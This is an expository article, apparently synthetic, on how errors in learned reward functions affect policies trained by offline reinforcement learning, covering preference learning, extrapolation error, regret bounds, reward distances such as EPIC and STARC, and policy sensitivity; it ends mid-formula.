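# How errors in a learned reward function affect policies trained by offline reinforcement learning

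## Training a policy from recorded data with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Usually the program learns online, by trying actions and adjusting to what follows. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), it learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives medical treatment as a case where this may be the only workable approach. Nobody would let a half-trained system experiment on patients, but records of past treatments already exist.

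Recorded data shows what happened but often lacks a reward, the number that rates how good it was. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a household robot and a car in busy city traffic as examples. One way to supply the reward is to learn it from people's judgements of recorded behaviour. The learned reward is an approximation, and its errors sometimes harm the policy trained on it and sometimes hardly matter.

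### Basic terms

At each step, the environment is in some state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds). The agent takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function r assigns the step a number, r(s, a). A transition (s, a, r, s′) records one step. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions from start to finish, and a segment is a consecutive part of a trajectory. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset.

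The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so that, loosely speaking, the agent looks about a hundred steps ahead. The value function Q gives the return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies

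Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the action that π picks in s′. Many algorithms estimate Q by adjusting a neural network until the two sides roughly agree on the recorded transitions, and then shift the policy towards actions with a high Q.

The true reward r defines success, and the learned reward r̂ replaces it during training. Return means true return unless stated otherwise. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the trained policy. The reward error is the difference between r̂ and r, and its size depends heavily on how it is measured. For example, a reward model can have an average error of 0.01 over a million recorded transitions but a maximum error of 1 over all state-action pairs, reached in a few states that the robot almost never visited.

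### From recordings to a policy

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a procedure that trains a policy without interacting with the environment after the data is recorded.

Training starts from a dataset of trajectories without rewards. The trajectories need not come from an expert or from anyone attempting the task. In one example, the dataset recorded a simulated point robot travelling between random places in a maze on a 5-by-3 grid. The person training the robot wanted counter-clockwise laps of the whole maze, but no recorded trajectory contained a full lap.

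The program then takes pairs of segments from the dataset and replays them for a person, who chooses the better one. People find these comparisons easier to give than numerical scores or skilled demonstrations, but comparisons still take time, so Shin and colleagues select the pairs carefully. In one version, they train several reward networks from different random starting points. If a fraction p of the networks predicts that segment A is better than segment B, the pair gets the score p(1 − p), which is highest when the networks split evenly. The person then judges the pair with the highest score.

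To turn the answers into a reward function, Shin and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R̂(A) for the sum of r̂ over the steps of segment A. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R̂(A)) / [ exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)) ].

If the sums are 5 and 3, the probability is about 0.88; if they are equal, it is one half. Training adjusts the network that computes r̂ to maximize the probability of the answers people gave. The model allows for occasional mistakes in those answers, since it always gives the worse segment some chance of being preferred, and a larger chance when the sums are close.

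Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot fix the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to r̂ at every step changes both sums in the formula by the same amount and leaves the probability unchanged. This is harmless when every episode runs for the same number of steps. But when an episode can end early, for example because a robot falls over, a positive constant encourages the robot to stay up and a negative one encourages it to fall. The comparisons also don't determine which step within a segment earned the reward, because the formula uses only the sum. Kaufmann and colleagues warn more generally that the reward is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train a policy, and that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

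Next, the program runs r̂ over every transition in the dataset and stores the result as that transition's reward. A small number of human answers thus provides reward labels for perhaps a million transitions. An offline RL algorithm then trains a policy on the relabelled data. This worked for the point robot, whose policy drove counter-clockwise laps by joining pieces of routes that appeared only separately in the dataset.

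In the online version of this procedure, people can check the policy's behaviour during training. The generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe alternates between reward learning and policy training, and people judge new trajectories from the current policy. If the policy has found a way to score well on r̂ without doing the task, a labeller can see this in the trajectories and mark them down. In the offline version, the dataset and labels are fixed, so nobody sees the policy's behaviour until training is over.

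### Actions missing from the data

Even with a perfect reward, offline RL can overestimate the value of actions missing from the dataset. To update Q(s, a), the algorithm needs Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. The dataset may contain no example of a′ in s′, but the network still outputs a value, which is sometimes far too high. Training then pushes the policy towards these overestimated actions. Levine and colleagues point out that an online agent would try such an action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains and feeds into later updates.

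Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm at the time, on fixed data. In one experiment, two agents learned side by side with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that went into the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When trained only on an expert's recordings, the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with another standard algorithm in which the return first rose and then collapsed during training. Enlarging the dataset generally did not prevent the collapse.

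The common remedy is pessimism, in which the algorithm scores policies by a deliberately low estimate of their value, so that poorly covered actions count as bad. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the states and actions that a policy would visit. One simple method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action, where n is the number of times the dataset contains that action in that state, so four times as many records halve the penalty. Other methods achieve a similar effect by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or by directly lowering the values of unfamiliar actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) includes an overview of these methods.

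Pessimistic algorithms were designed to address errors in value estimates, but they also change how errors in the learned reward affect the policy. They balance a high learned reward against staying close to the data, so the reward is not the only influence on the policy.

### The algorithms

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use recorded data. It trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores rewards, which makes it a useful baseline. Its weakness is that one mistake can take the policy into states unlike those in the dataset, where it keeps making mistakes. Levine and colleagues cite a proof that if the cloned policy errs with probability ε in states like those in the dataset, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow in proportion to H²ε, compared with Hε for a learner that can also collect the correct actions for states it reaches itself.

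Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also imitates the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that turned out better than average for their state. The Decision Transformer treats a trajectory as a sequence, as a language model treats text. It learns to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return still to be collected. At test time, the user specifies a high return.

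Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to value training that lowers the values of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from actions in the dataset, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as in-sample learning. It then obtains a policy by weighted imitation.

Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) and pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI) both choose the value function that gives the current policy the lowest score while still roughly fitting the data, then improve the policy against it. The score is the policy's estimated return in PSPI, while in ATAC it is measured relative to the behaviour policy.

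### The test sets

Most experiments on reward error use simulators because the true reward is known. An experimenter can withhold it during training, then use it to score the finished policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that human labels are often simulated too.

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled the standard collection. Its best-known tasks make simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) run forward, and the datasets for each robot differ in who did the recording:

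- random: an untrained policy
- medium: a partly trained policy
- medium-replay: everything that a policy experienced on the way to the medium level
- medium-expert: an equal mixture of expert and weaker data

Other tasks include AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only on reaching its goal, and Adroit, where a simulated hand opens doors and hammers nails, in some datasets with only 25 human demonstrations to learn from. To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues convert returns to a normalized score:

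normalized score = 100 × (policy's return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Random actions thus score 0 and a reference expert 100. A policy can land outside that range.

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes D4RL as still the default benchmark, rebuilds its navigation and manipulation data on maintained software, and adds new locomotion datasets. Scores on the new locomotion datasets are not comparable with older ones, because the reference experts are stronger (by a factor of 1.49 on Walker2d). In the paper's baseline runs on the new Hopper datasets, behaviour cloning averages 95.4, CQL 94.5 and IQL 94.8. Behaviour cloning does as well as the other two methods without using the reward, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that the reward was good. On the point mazes, where a ball has to reach varying goals, CQL averages 76.5, behaviour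 cloning 58.3 and IQL only 44.8. All these averages use the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates every method's score.

The second test set, *Meta-World* (2019), consists of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object and placing it. It was designed for agents that learn many tasks at once, but offline researchers use recordings made in it. Agents are scored by the share of attempts that succeed. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had been comparing results across two versions of the hand-written rewards. In the pick-and-place task, one version reaches about 1,200 on success and the other at most 10. Trained online on the same ten tasks, one algorithm succeeded 26.2% of the time with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer. Both versions were meant to describe the same tasks, so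 online training, at least, can be very sensitive to how the reward is written.

### Where reward errors come from

A learned reward can be wrong because people gave too few labels. Many reward functions fit a handful of comparisons equally well, and which one the network learns depends partly on its random initialization. Shin and colleagues use this by training several networks and checking where their rewards disagree. Occasional careless answers have much the same effect as missing ones, and collecting more labels gradually reduces it.

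Labelling errors can also be systematic. Suppose labellers mistake a forward lean for speed and regularly prefer the hopper that leans. The reward model will learn to assign higher reward to leaning, and another thousand labels from the same people will only make it more confident. Disagreement between networks won't reveal the error, because they have all learned it.

The remaining source of reward error is transitions unlike those that people labelled. A reward model fitted to segments of steady running may have little basis for scoring a stumble. Selecting pairs by disagreement helps if the dataset contains stumbles, because people can then be asked about them. If it contains none, no label can help. The harm is then indirect, because the algorithms described above evaluate r̂ only on recorded transitions, and the value function extrapolates from those rewards to transitions outside the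 data.

Even a very large reward error does not necessarily cause large regret. Li and colleagues obtained good policies on many of these datasets using rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true rewards. Whether an error changes the policy that training produces is therefore a separate question from whether that change lowers the policy's true return.

Errors in the learned reward are harmful when they move the policy to behaviour that scores highly under r̂ but not under r. Doubling every reward is a large error, but it leaves the best policy unchanged. (A pessimistic algorithm may still respond, because a penalty of fixed size now weighs half as much against the reward.) A very small error can make a robot switch between two routes of almost equal length, but the robot loses almost no true reward by switching.

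## How much return a reward error can cost

The robot's small loss from switching routes is one case of a general bound. If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The proof also shows why a small error on the dataset does not guarantee this bound.

### The worst-case bound

Suppose the learned reward r̂(s, a) differs from the true reward r(s, a) by at most ε for every state-action pair. Let J(π) be the return of a policy π under r, and Ĵ(π) its return under r̂. Let π* be the policy that maximizes J, and π̂ the policy that maximizes Ĵ.

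For any policy π, the two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, and later steps count for less:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Now take the regret and add and subtract the learned returns of both policies:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy beats π̂ under r̂. Each of the other brackets compares the true and learned returns of a single policy, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

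J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε, so a maximum error of 0.01 can reduce return by at most 2 units. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and the loss is at most 2% of that range. A discount factor of 0.999 raises the multiplier to 2,000 and the highest possible return to 1,000, so the loss is still at most 2%. At ε = 0.5, the bound equals the whole range of returns and is therefore uninformative.

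The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose a robot chooses once between two loops and then stays in its loop forever. The better loop gives a reward of 0.52 per step and the worse one gives 0.50. If r̂ is 0.01 too low on the better loop and 0.01 too high on the worse one, both appear to give 0.51, and training may pick either. Picking the worse loop loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total, which is exactly 200ε. A loss this large requires errors of the maximum size at every step of both loops, in opposite directions, and a real reward model will usually lead to a smaller loss.

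The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy under r̂. If the trained policy's return under r̂ is δ below that of the best policy, the bound grows to 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ. In offline RL, extrapolation error and pessimism may make δ large.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can use a fixed dataset to check the maximum error over all state-action pairs. Researchers can measure the error only on recorded transitions, and only on a benchmark where the true reward is known.

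### Which errors count

To see which errors matter, it helps to separate what a policy does from how the reward function scores it. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends on the pair (s, a). These shares add up to 1. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the fact that the return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment:

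J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a).

Putting this into the three brackets above gives an exact formula for the regret:

regret = 1/(1 − γ) × [ Σ d^π̂ (r̂ − r) + Σ d^π* (r − r̂) ] − [ Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*) ].

The sum weighted by d^π̂ is how much r̂ overrates the chosen policy's behavior, and the sum weighted by d^π* is how much it underrates the best policy's behavior. The last bracket is how much higher the return of π̂ is than that of π* under the learned reward. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound.

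A reward error on a state-action pair that neither the chosen policy nor the best policy visits adds nothing to the regret, however large the error is. Underrating a bad action that the chosen policy avoids also adds nothing. Overrating the best policy's actions even helps, because it makes that policy more likely to be chosen.

The dataset appears nowhere in this formula. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset made up of the pair (s, a). The average reward error on the dataset is then Σ μ |r̂ − r|, which weights each error by how often the pair was recorded. The regret weights it by how often the two policies visit the pair. To get from one to the other, let C(π) be the largest ratio d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a), known as the coverage coefficient. Then

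regret ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] × (average error on the dataset) / (1 − γ).

If a policy visits a state-action pair that the dataset lacks, the policy's coefficient is infinite and the average error gives no bound. A dataset of good behaviour may well cover π*, but π̂ is harder to cover because it depends on r̂. Optimization moves the policy towards pairs that r̂ scores highly, including those it scores highly only by mistake.

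### A one-step example

Consider a task with one state, one step and three possible actions.

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.399 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The learned reward is exact for A and B, which make up 99.9% of the data, so its average error on the dataset is 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.001. But the best action under r̂ is C, whose true reward is 0. A policy that chooses C therefore has a regret of 0.8, the largest possible in this task.

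The formula gives the same answer. The learned reward r̂ overrates C, the chosen action, by 1.0. It rates A, the best action, correctly and scores it 0.2 below C. The regret is therefore 1.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The policy that always picks C has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.001 = 1,000, so an average error of 0.001 can become an error of 1.0 on the action the policy takes.

For the common action B to overtake A, the learned reward would have to overrate B by more than 0.1, which would raise the average error to about 0.04. That is forty times the error that C caused, yet choosing B would lower the return by only 0.1. A pessimistic algorithm could avoid C by penalizing it for its rarity, but plain maximization of r̂ applies no such penalty.

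### Errors that cost nothing

Doubling every reward costs nothing because it doubles every return, and any other positive factor also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a maze, Φ could be minus the distance to the exit, so that the robot earns extra for getting closer. Over T steps, the added rewards sum to

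[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. No policy can influence the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Suppose Φ is 100 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, entering that state adds 99 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 100. The maximum reward error is 100, which gives a uselessly loose worst-case bound of 20,000, but the regret is zero.

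Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who also showed in 1999 that for any additive change other than shaping, there is some reward and some environment in which none of the original best policies remains best. Within a single known environment, an action's reward can also be redistributed among its possible next states without harm, as long as the expected reward stays the same. This doesn't change r(s, a), which already averages over next states. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

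Comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal a constant c added to every reward. This error is harmless if episodes never end, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), but if episodes can end, even a small constant can greatly reduce the learned policy's true return.

For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for pressing a button, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.99, the best policy presses the button immediately and has a return of 1. Now suppose r̂ adds 0.02 to the reward at every step. Under r̂, pressing immediately has a return of 1.02, but never pressing has a return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. The best policy under r̂ therefore never presses the button, and its true return is 0. Any constant above about 0.0101 has the same effect.

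The shift isn't uniform, because the end of an episode is equivalent to a state in which the robot earns 0 forever, and r̂ adds nothing there. Shaping has the same problem if Φ isn't zero where episodes end, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on when and where the policy stops.

### Distances between reward functions

Because of these harmless changes, the size of the difference between two rewards is a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of rewards. A reward and a thousand times that reward are far apart but rank all policies identically. Multiplying the same reward by a tiny positive number and by its negative gives two almost equal rewards that rank the policies in opposite orders. The worst-case bound still holds, because shrinking the rewards also shrinks the returns. The regret is small in absolute terms, but it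 may be as large as the whole gap in return between the best and worst policies.

Training a policy on the learned reward and checking its true return is also an incomplete test, because it covers only one environment. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid. Both rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds. The best policies differ when the robot can slip, because under one of the rewards it is then better to accept a penalty of 1 to stay away from a "cliff" with a penalty of 4.

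Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the rewards directly. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ],

where S and S′ are states and A an action, all drawn at random from chosen distributions. If shaping has raised the reward for entering s′, it has lowered the rewards for leaving s′ by a matching amount, and the expectation cancels the two. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

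The EPIC distance depends heavily on the choice of transitions. In the three-action example, it depends only on the correlation between the columns of true and learned rewards. The distance is about 0.30 when the actions are weighted by the dataset, but rises to about 0.97 when they are weighted equally, which means the two rewards are almost opposites.

The theorem that links EPIC to regret includes this dependence. If π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward, its regret is at most

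16 K ‖r‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward and K is a coverage factor. K must be large enough that K times the weight of each transition is at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at any given time. K thus does the same job as the coverage coefficient, and a transition of zero weight that one of the policies makes leaves the regret unbounded.

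Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a ball must go around a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward called Mirage, which was identical to the true reward except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They also learned a reward from simulated preference comparisons. For each reward, they measured the EPIC distance from the true reward on three sets of transitions, then trained policies in the simulator.

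| Reward used in training | Distance on random data | Distance on expert data | Distance on mixed data | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward on expert data, because the expert never went near the far-off spot. On random data, its measured distance from the true reward was about a quarter of the preference-learned reward's. But policies trained on the preference-learned reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true one, while policies trained on Mirage failed. Only a mixture of expert and random actions revealed the problem, because the expert's actions carried the ball around the wall and the random ones made it stray from the goal. Gleave and colleagues designed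 Mirage to defeat their measure, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

A less artificial case in the same experiments used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and a policy together from demonstrations. One version produced a policy with a return of −5.43, close to the best possible. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished reward, the average return was −27.3. They suggest that the reward was reasonable on transitions from the policy trained alongside it, but not on those that a new policy tried during training.

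EPIC has other limits for offline use. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) notes that EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the outputs are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, accounts for the environment's dynamics. EPIC also ignores constant shifts in reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists these shifts, along with scaling and shaping, as changes that preserve the best policy, but a shift can change the best policy when episodes can end. In the button example, the learned reward ruins the policy even though its EPIC distance on recorded steps is zero.

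STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance also removes shaping, for instance by using the value function of some fixed policy as the potential, and it averages over the next states that can follow each action. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues proved that, whenever r̂ ranks a policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

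J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the given environment and choice of STARC distance. This holds for any two policies, so it still applies when training stops short of the best one. The loss is also measured against what was at stake. The EPIC bound uses the size of the reward instead, which can be enormous even when all policies have nearly the same return.

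They also proved a lower bound. For any two rewards, there is a pair of policies that r̂ ranks wrongly (or as equal) and whose true returns differ by at least a fixed multiple of the distance, again relative to the range of returns. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. A large distance may still do no harm, because training may never move from the better policy of that pair to the worse one, and in offline RL the data may even prevent training from reaching the worse policy.

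Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, the STARC estimates ranked five rewards in the expected order, but their absolute values were far off. The estimated distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.9 instead of 0, compared with 1.7 for the negated reward. Skalse and colleagues think sampling noise inflates the estimates.

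Benchmarks provide the true reward for comparison, but a distance estimated from a fixed dataset still covers only the transitions in that dataset. It can therefore miss an error like Mirage, just as the average error does.

### Rewards inferred with a wrong model of people

All these bounds take the reward error as given. When the reward is learned from human behaviour, the error depends partly on how well the algorithm models people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, so it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions follow from what they want. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the value of the action if the person acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably they pick the better action.

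Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model of how behaviour depends on reward is slightly wrong. They measured this with a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank policies identically, 0.5 that they are roughly unrelated, and 1 that they rank policies in opposite orders.

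A wrong β is harmless. The behaviour depends only on β times the reward, so the algorithm infers a rescaled reward, which ranks policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is wrong, however slightly, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions affect what happens next. In their example, a person can go from a start to a finish either directly or through a halfway point. Suppose the person discounts with 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99. Adding 980 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next step doesn't change the detour's value to the person, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so their behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the detour's value falls by 10, since 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. Scaling up these changes widens the gap, and reversing their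 signs reverses it. Two people could therefore behave identically even though their rewards, evaluated with 0.99, rank the routes in opposite orders. The algorithm infers the same reward from both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so a mismatch of 0.01 would be modest.

The same limit of 0.5 applies if the algorithm has a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. Suppose a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both explain the person's behaviour equally well. On a grid without slipping, a step to the right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

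Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. Under any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, two almost opposite rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour. For example, two people with opposite preferences both act almost at random if their preferences are very weak. Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't solve this, because a large shaping term can supply that size without affecting behaviour. Any finite set of demonstrations only approximates the person's policy, so the observed behaviour always contains some error.

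These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards that serves as a counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the inferred reward might still be close to the truth in most cases, and that restricting the set of possible rewards could exclude the artificial ones, as long as the true reward stays in the set. The theorems also concern demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry model for comparisons contains neither a discount factor nor a model of the environment, so the examples above don't apply directly to it.

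Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues that tested many models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. A more accurate model of human behaviour can therefore be useful in practice, even though no small improvement is guaranteed to help.

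## When a small reward change alters the chosen policy

The regret bound limits how much a reward error can reduce return, but even a tiny error can change the policy. Whether it does depends on how close the values of the competing actions are in each state.

### Values move gradually, actions jump

Let Q* be the value function of the best policy under the true reward r, and Q̂* its counterpart under the learned reward r̂. Q* satisfies

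Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q*(s′, b) ],

and Q̂* satisfies the same equation with r̂. Suppose the two rewards differ by at most ε for every state-action pair, and let D be the largest difference between Q* and Q̂*. On the right-hand side, the rewards differ by at most ε and the best next values by at most D. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) builds on this standard result to analyse how the best policy depends on the reward. Values change smoothly with the reward, and halving the reward error halves the largest possible change in value. But the best action is the one with the highest value, so it can change abruptly when two actions' values cross.

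The action gap of a state is the difference in Q* between its best and second-best actions. A reward error can lower the value of the best action by at most ε/(1 − γ) and raise the value of any other action by at most the same amount. The best action therefore stays the same in every state where

action gap > 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the reward error must stay below 0.005 if the gap is 1.0, and below 0.00005 if the gap is 0.01. Small gaps are common in robot control because a robot can often correct a slightly wrong movement at the next step, losing only a fraction of one step's reward.

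*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an environment with two states, A and B. Staying in either state earns 1, moving to the other earns 0, and γ = 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the action gap is 1 in both states. The condition therefore guarantees the best action for any error below 0.05, a limit that is exact for some patterns of error and too strict for others.

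Suppose r̂ is 0.05 too low for staying in A and 0.05 too high both for moving out of A and for staying in B. Staying in A then appears to be worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and moving to B 0.05 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.5. The two actions tie, and any larger error of this kind makes the agent move to B. Now suppose r̂ is too low for staying and too high for moving by the same amount in both states. The estimated future value is then the same after either action, so only the immediate rewards matter, and the best action changes only when the error reaches 0.5, ten times the guaranteed limit. An error changes the policy most easily when it consistently makes one part of the environment look better than another, because it then adds up over every later step.

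An error that raises or lowers the learned reward of every action in a state by the same amount can't change which action is chosen in a one-step problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), on learning rewards from fixed data, uses this fact to show that a greedy choice depends only on the differences in reward between actions. In a problem with many steps, shifting the rewards in only one state also changes the value of reaching that state, which can change the best action in other states.

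In a continuous state space, the condition cannot hold everywhere if the best action varies. An optimal policy divides the space into regions with different best actions. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies policies through the boundaries between these regions. Two actions tie on a boundary, so the action gap near it is close to zero. Even a tiny reward error can therefore shift the boundary slightly and change the policy's action in the states it crosses.

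Continuous actions, such as motor torques, also need a different treatment because they have no distinct second-best action. A torque very close to the best one is almost as good. If the estimated values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), the action that looks best has a true value within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the highest. If the values have a single peak, the chosen torque shifts slightly. If they have two peaks of nearly equal height, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right, the choice can jump between them.

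### The policy cliff

Xu's analysis covers finite environments and many continuous ones. If the best action in every state is unique, and remains unique for all rewards close to the original, then the best policy depends continuously on the reward, so the chosen action in each state approaches the original action as the learned reward approaches the original. In a finite environment, the policy is the same as the original once the error falls below a threshold that depends on the smallest action gap.

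Continuity fails when actions tie. Xu proves this by working backwards from values to rewards. Suppose a₁ and a₂ tie for best in some state, and the policy picks a₁. The proof adds a small amount η to the value of a₂ and leaves the value of a₁ alone. It then recovers the reward that would produce these new values by rearranging the equation for Q*:

r̂(s, a) = Q̂*(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q̂*(s′, b) ].

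The first term on the right has changed by at most η and the second by at most γη, so the new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)η. For every positive η, a₂ is the only best action under the new reward. As η shrinks to zero, the new reward converges to the original, but the policy keeps choosing a₂ instead of a₁.

Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If m actions tie, a policy that treats them equally gives each a probability of 1/m. After the perturbation, a₂ has probability 1. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, and here it is

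1 − 1/m = (m − 1)/m.

If a policy splits its probability evenly among tied actions, a reward change that favors one of them, however small, moves half the probability when two actions are tied and 90% when ten are. Exact ties can affect a whole environment. For example, all policies are tied when the reward is zero everywhere.

Yet if the original reward is the true one, the new policy has exactly the same true return as the old one, because a₁ and a₂ were both optimal under that reward. The theorem concerns the distance between policies, which can be large even when the new policy has no regret.

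### What a changed action costs

The cost of a changed policy follows from the action values. Let g(s, a) be the amount by which the true value Q*(s, a) falls short of the best value in state s. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, it gives up g(s, a) even if it acts perfectly afterwards. Adding up these losses gives

regret = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π̂(s, a) g(s, a),

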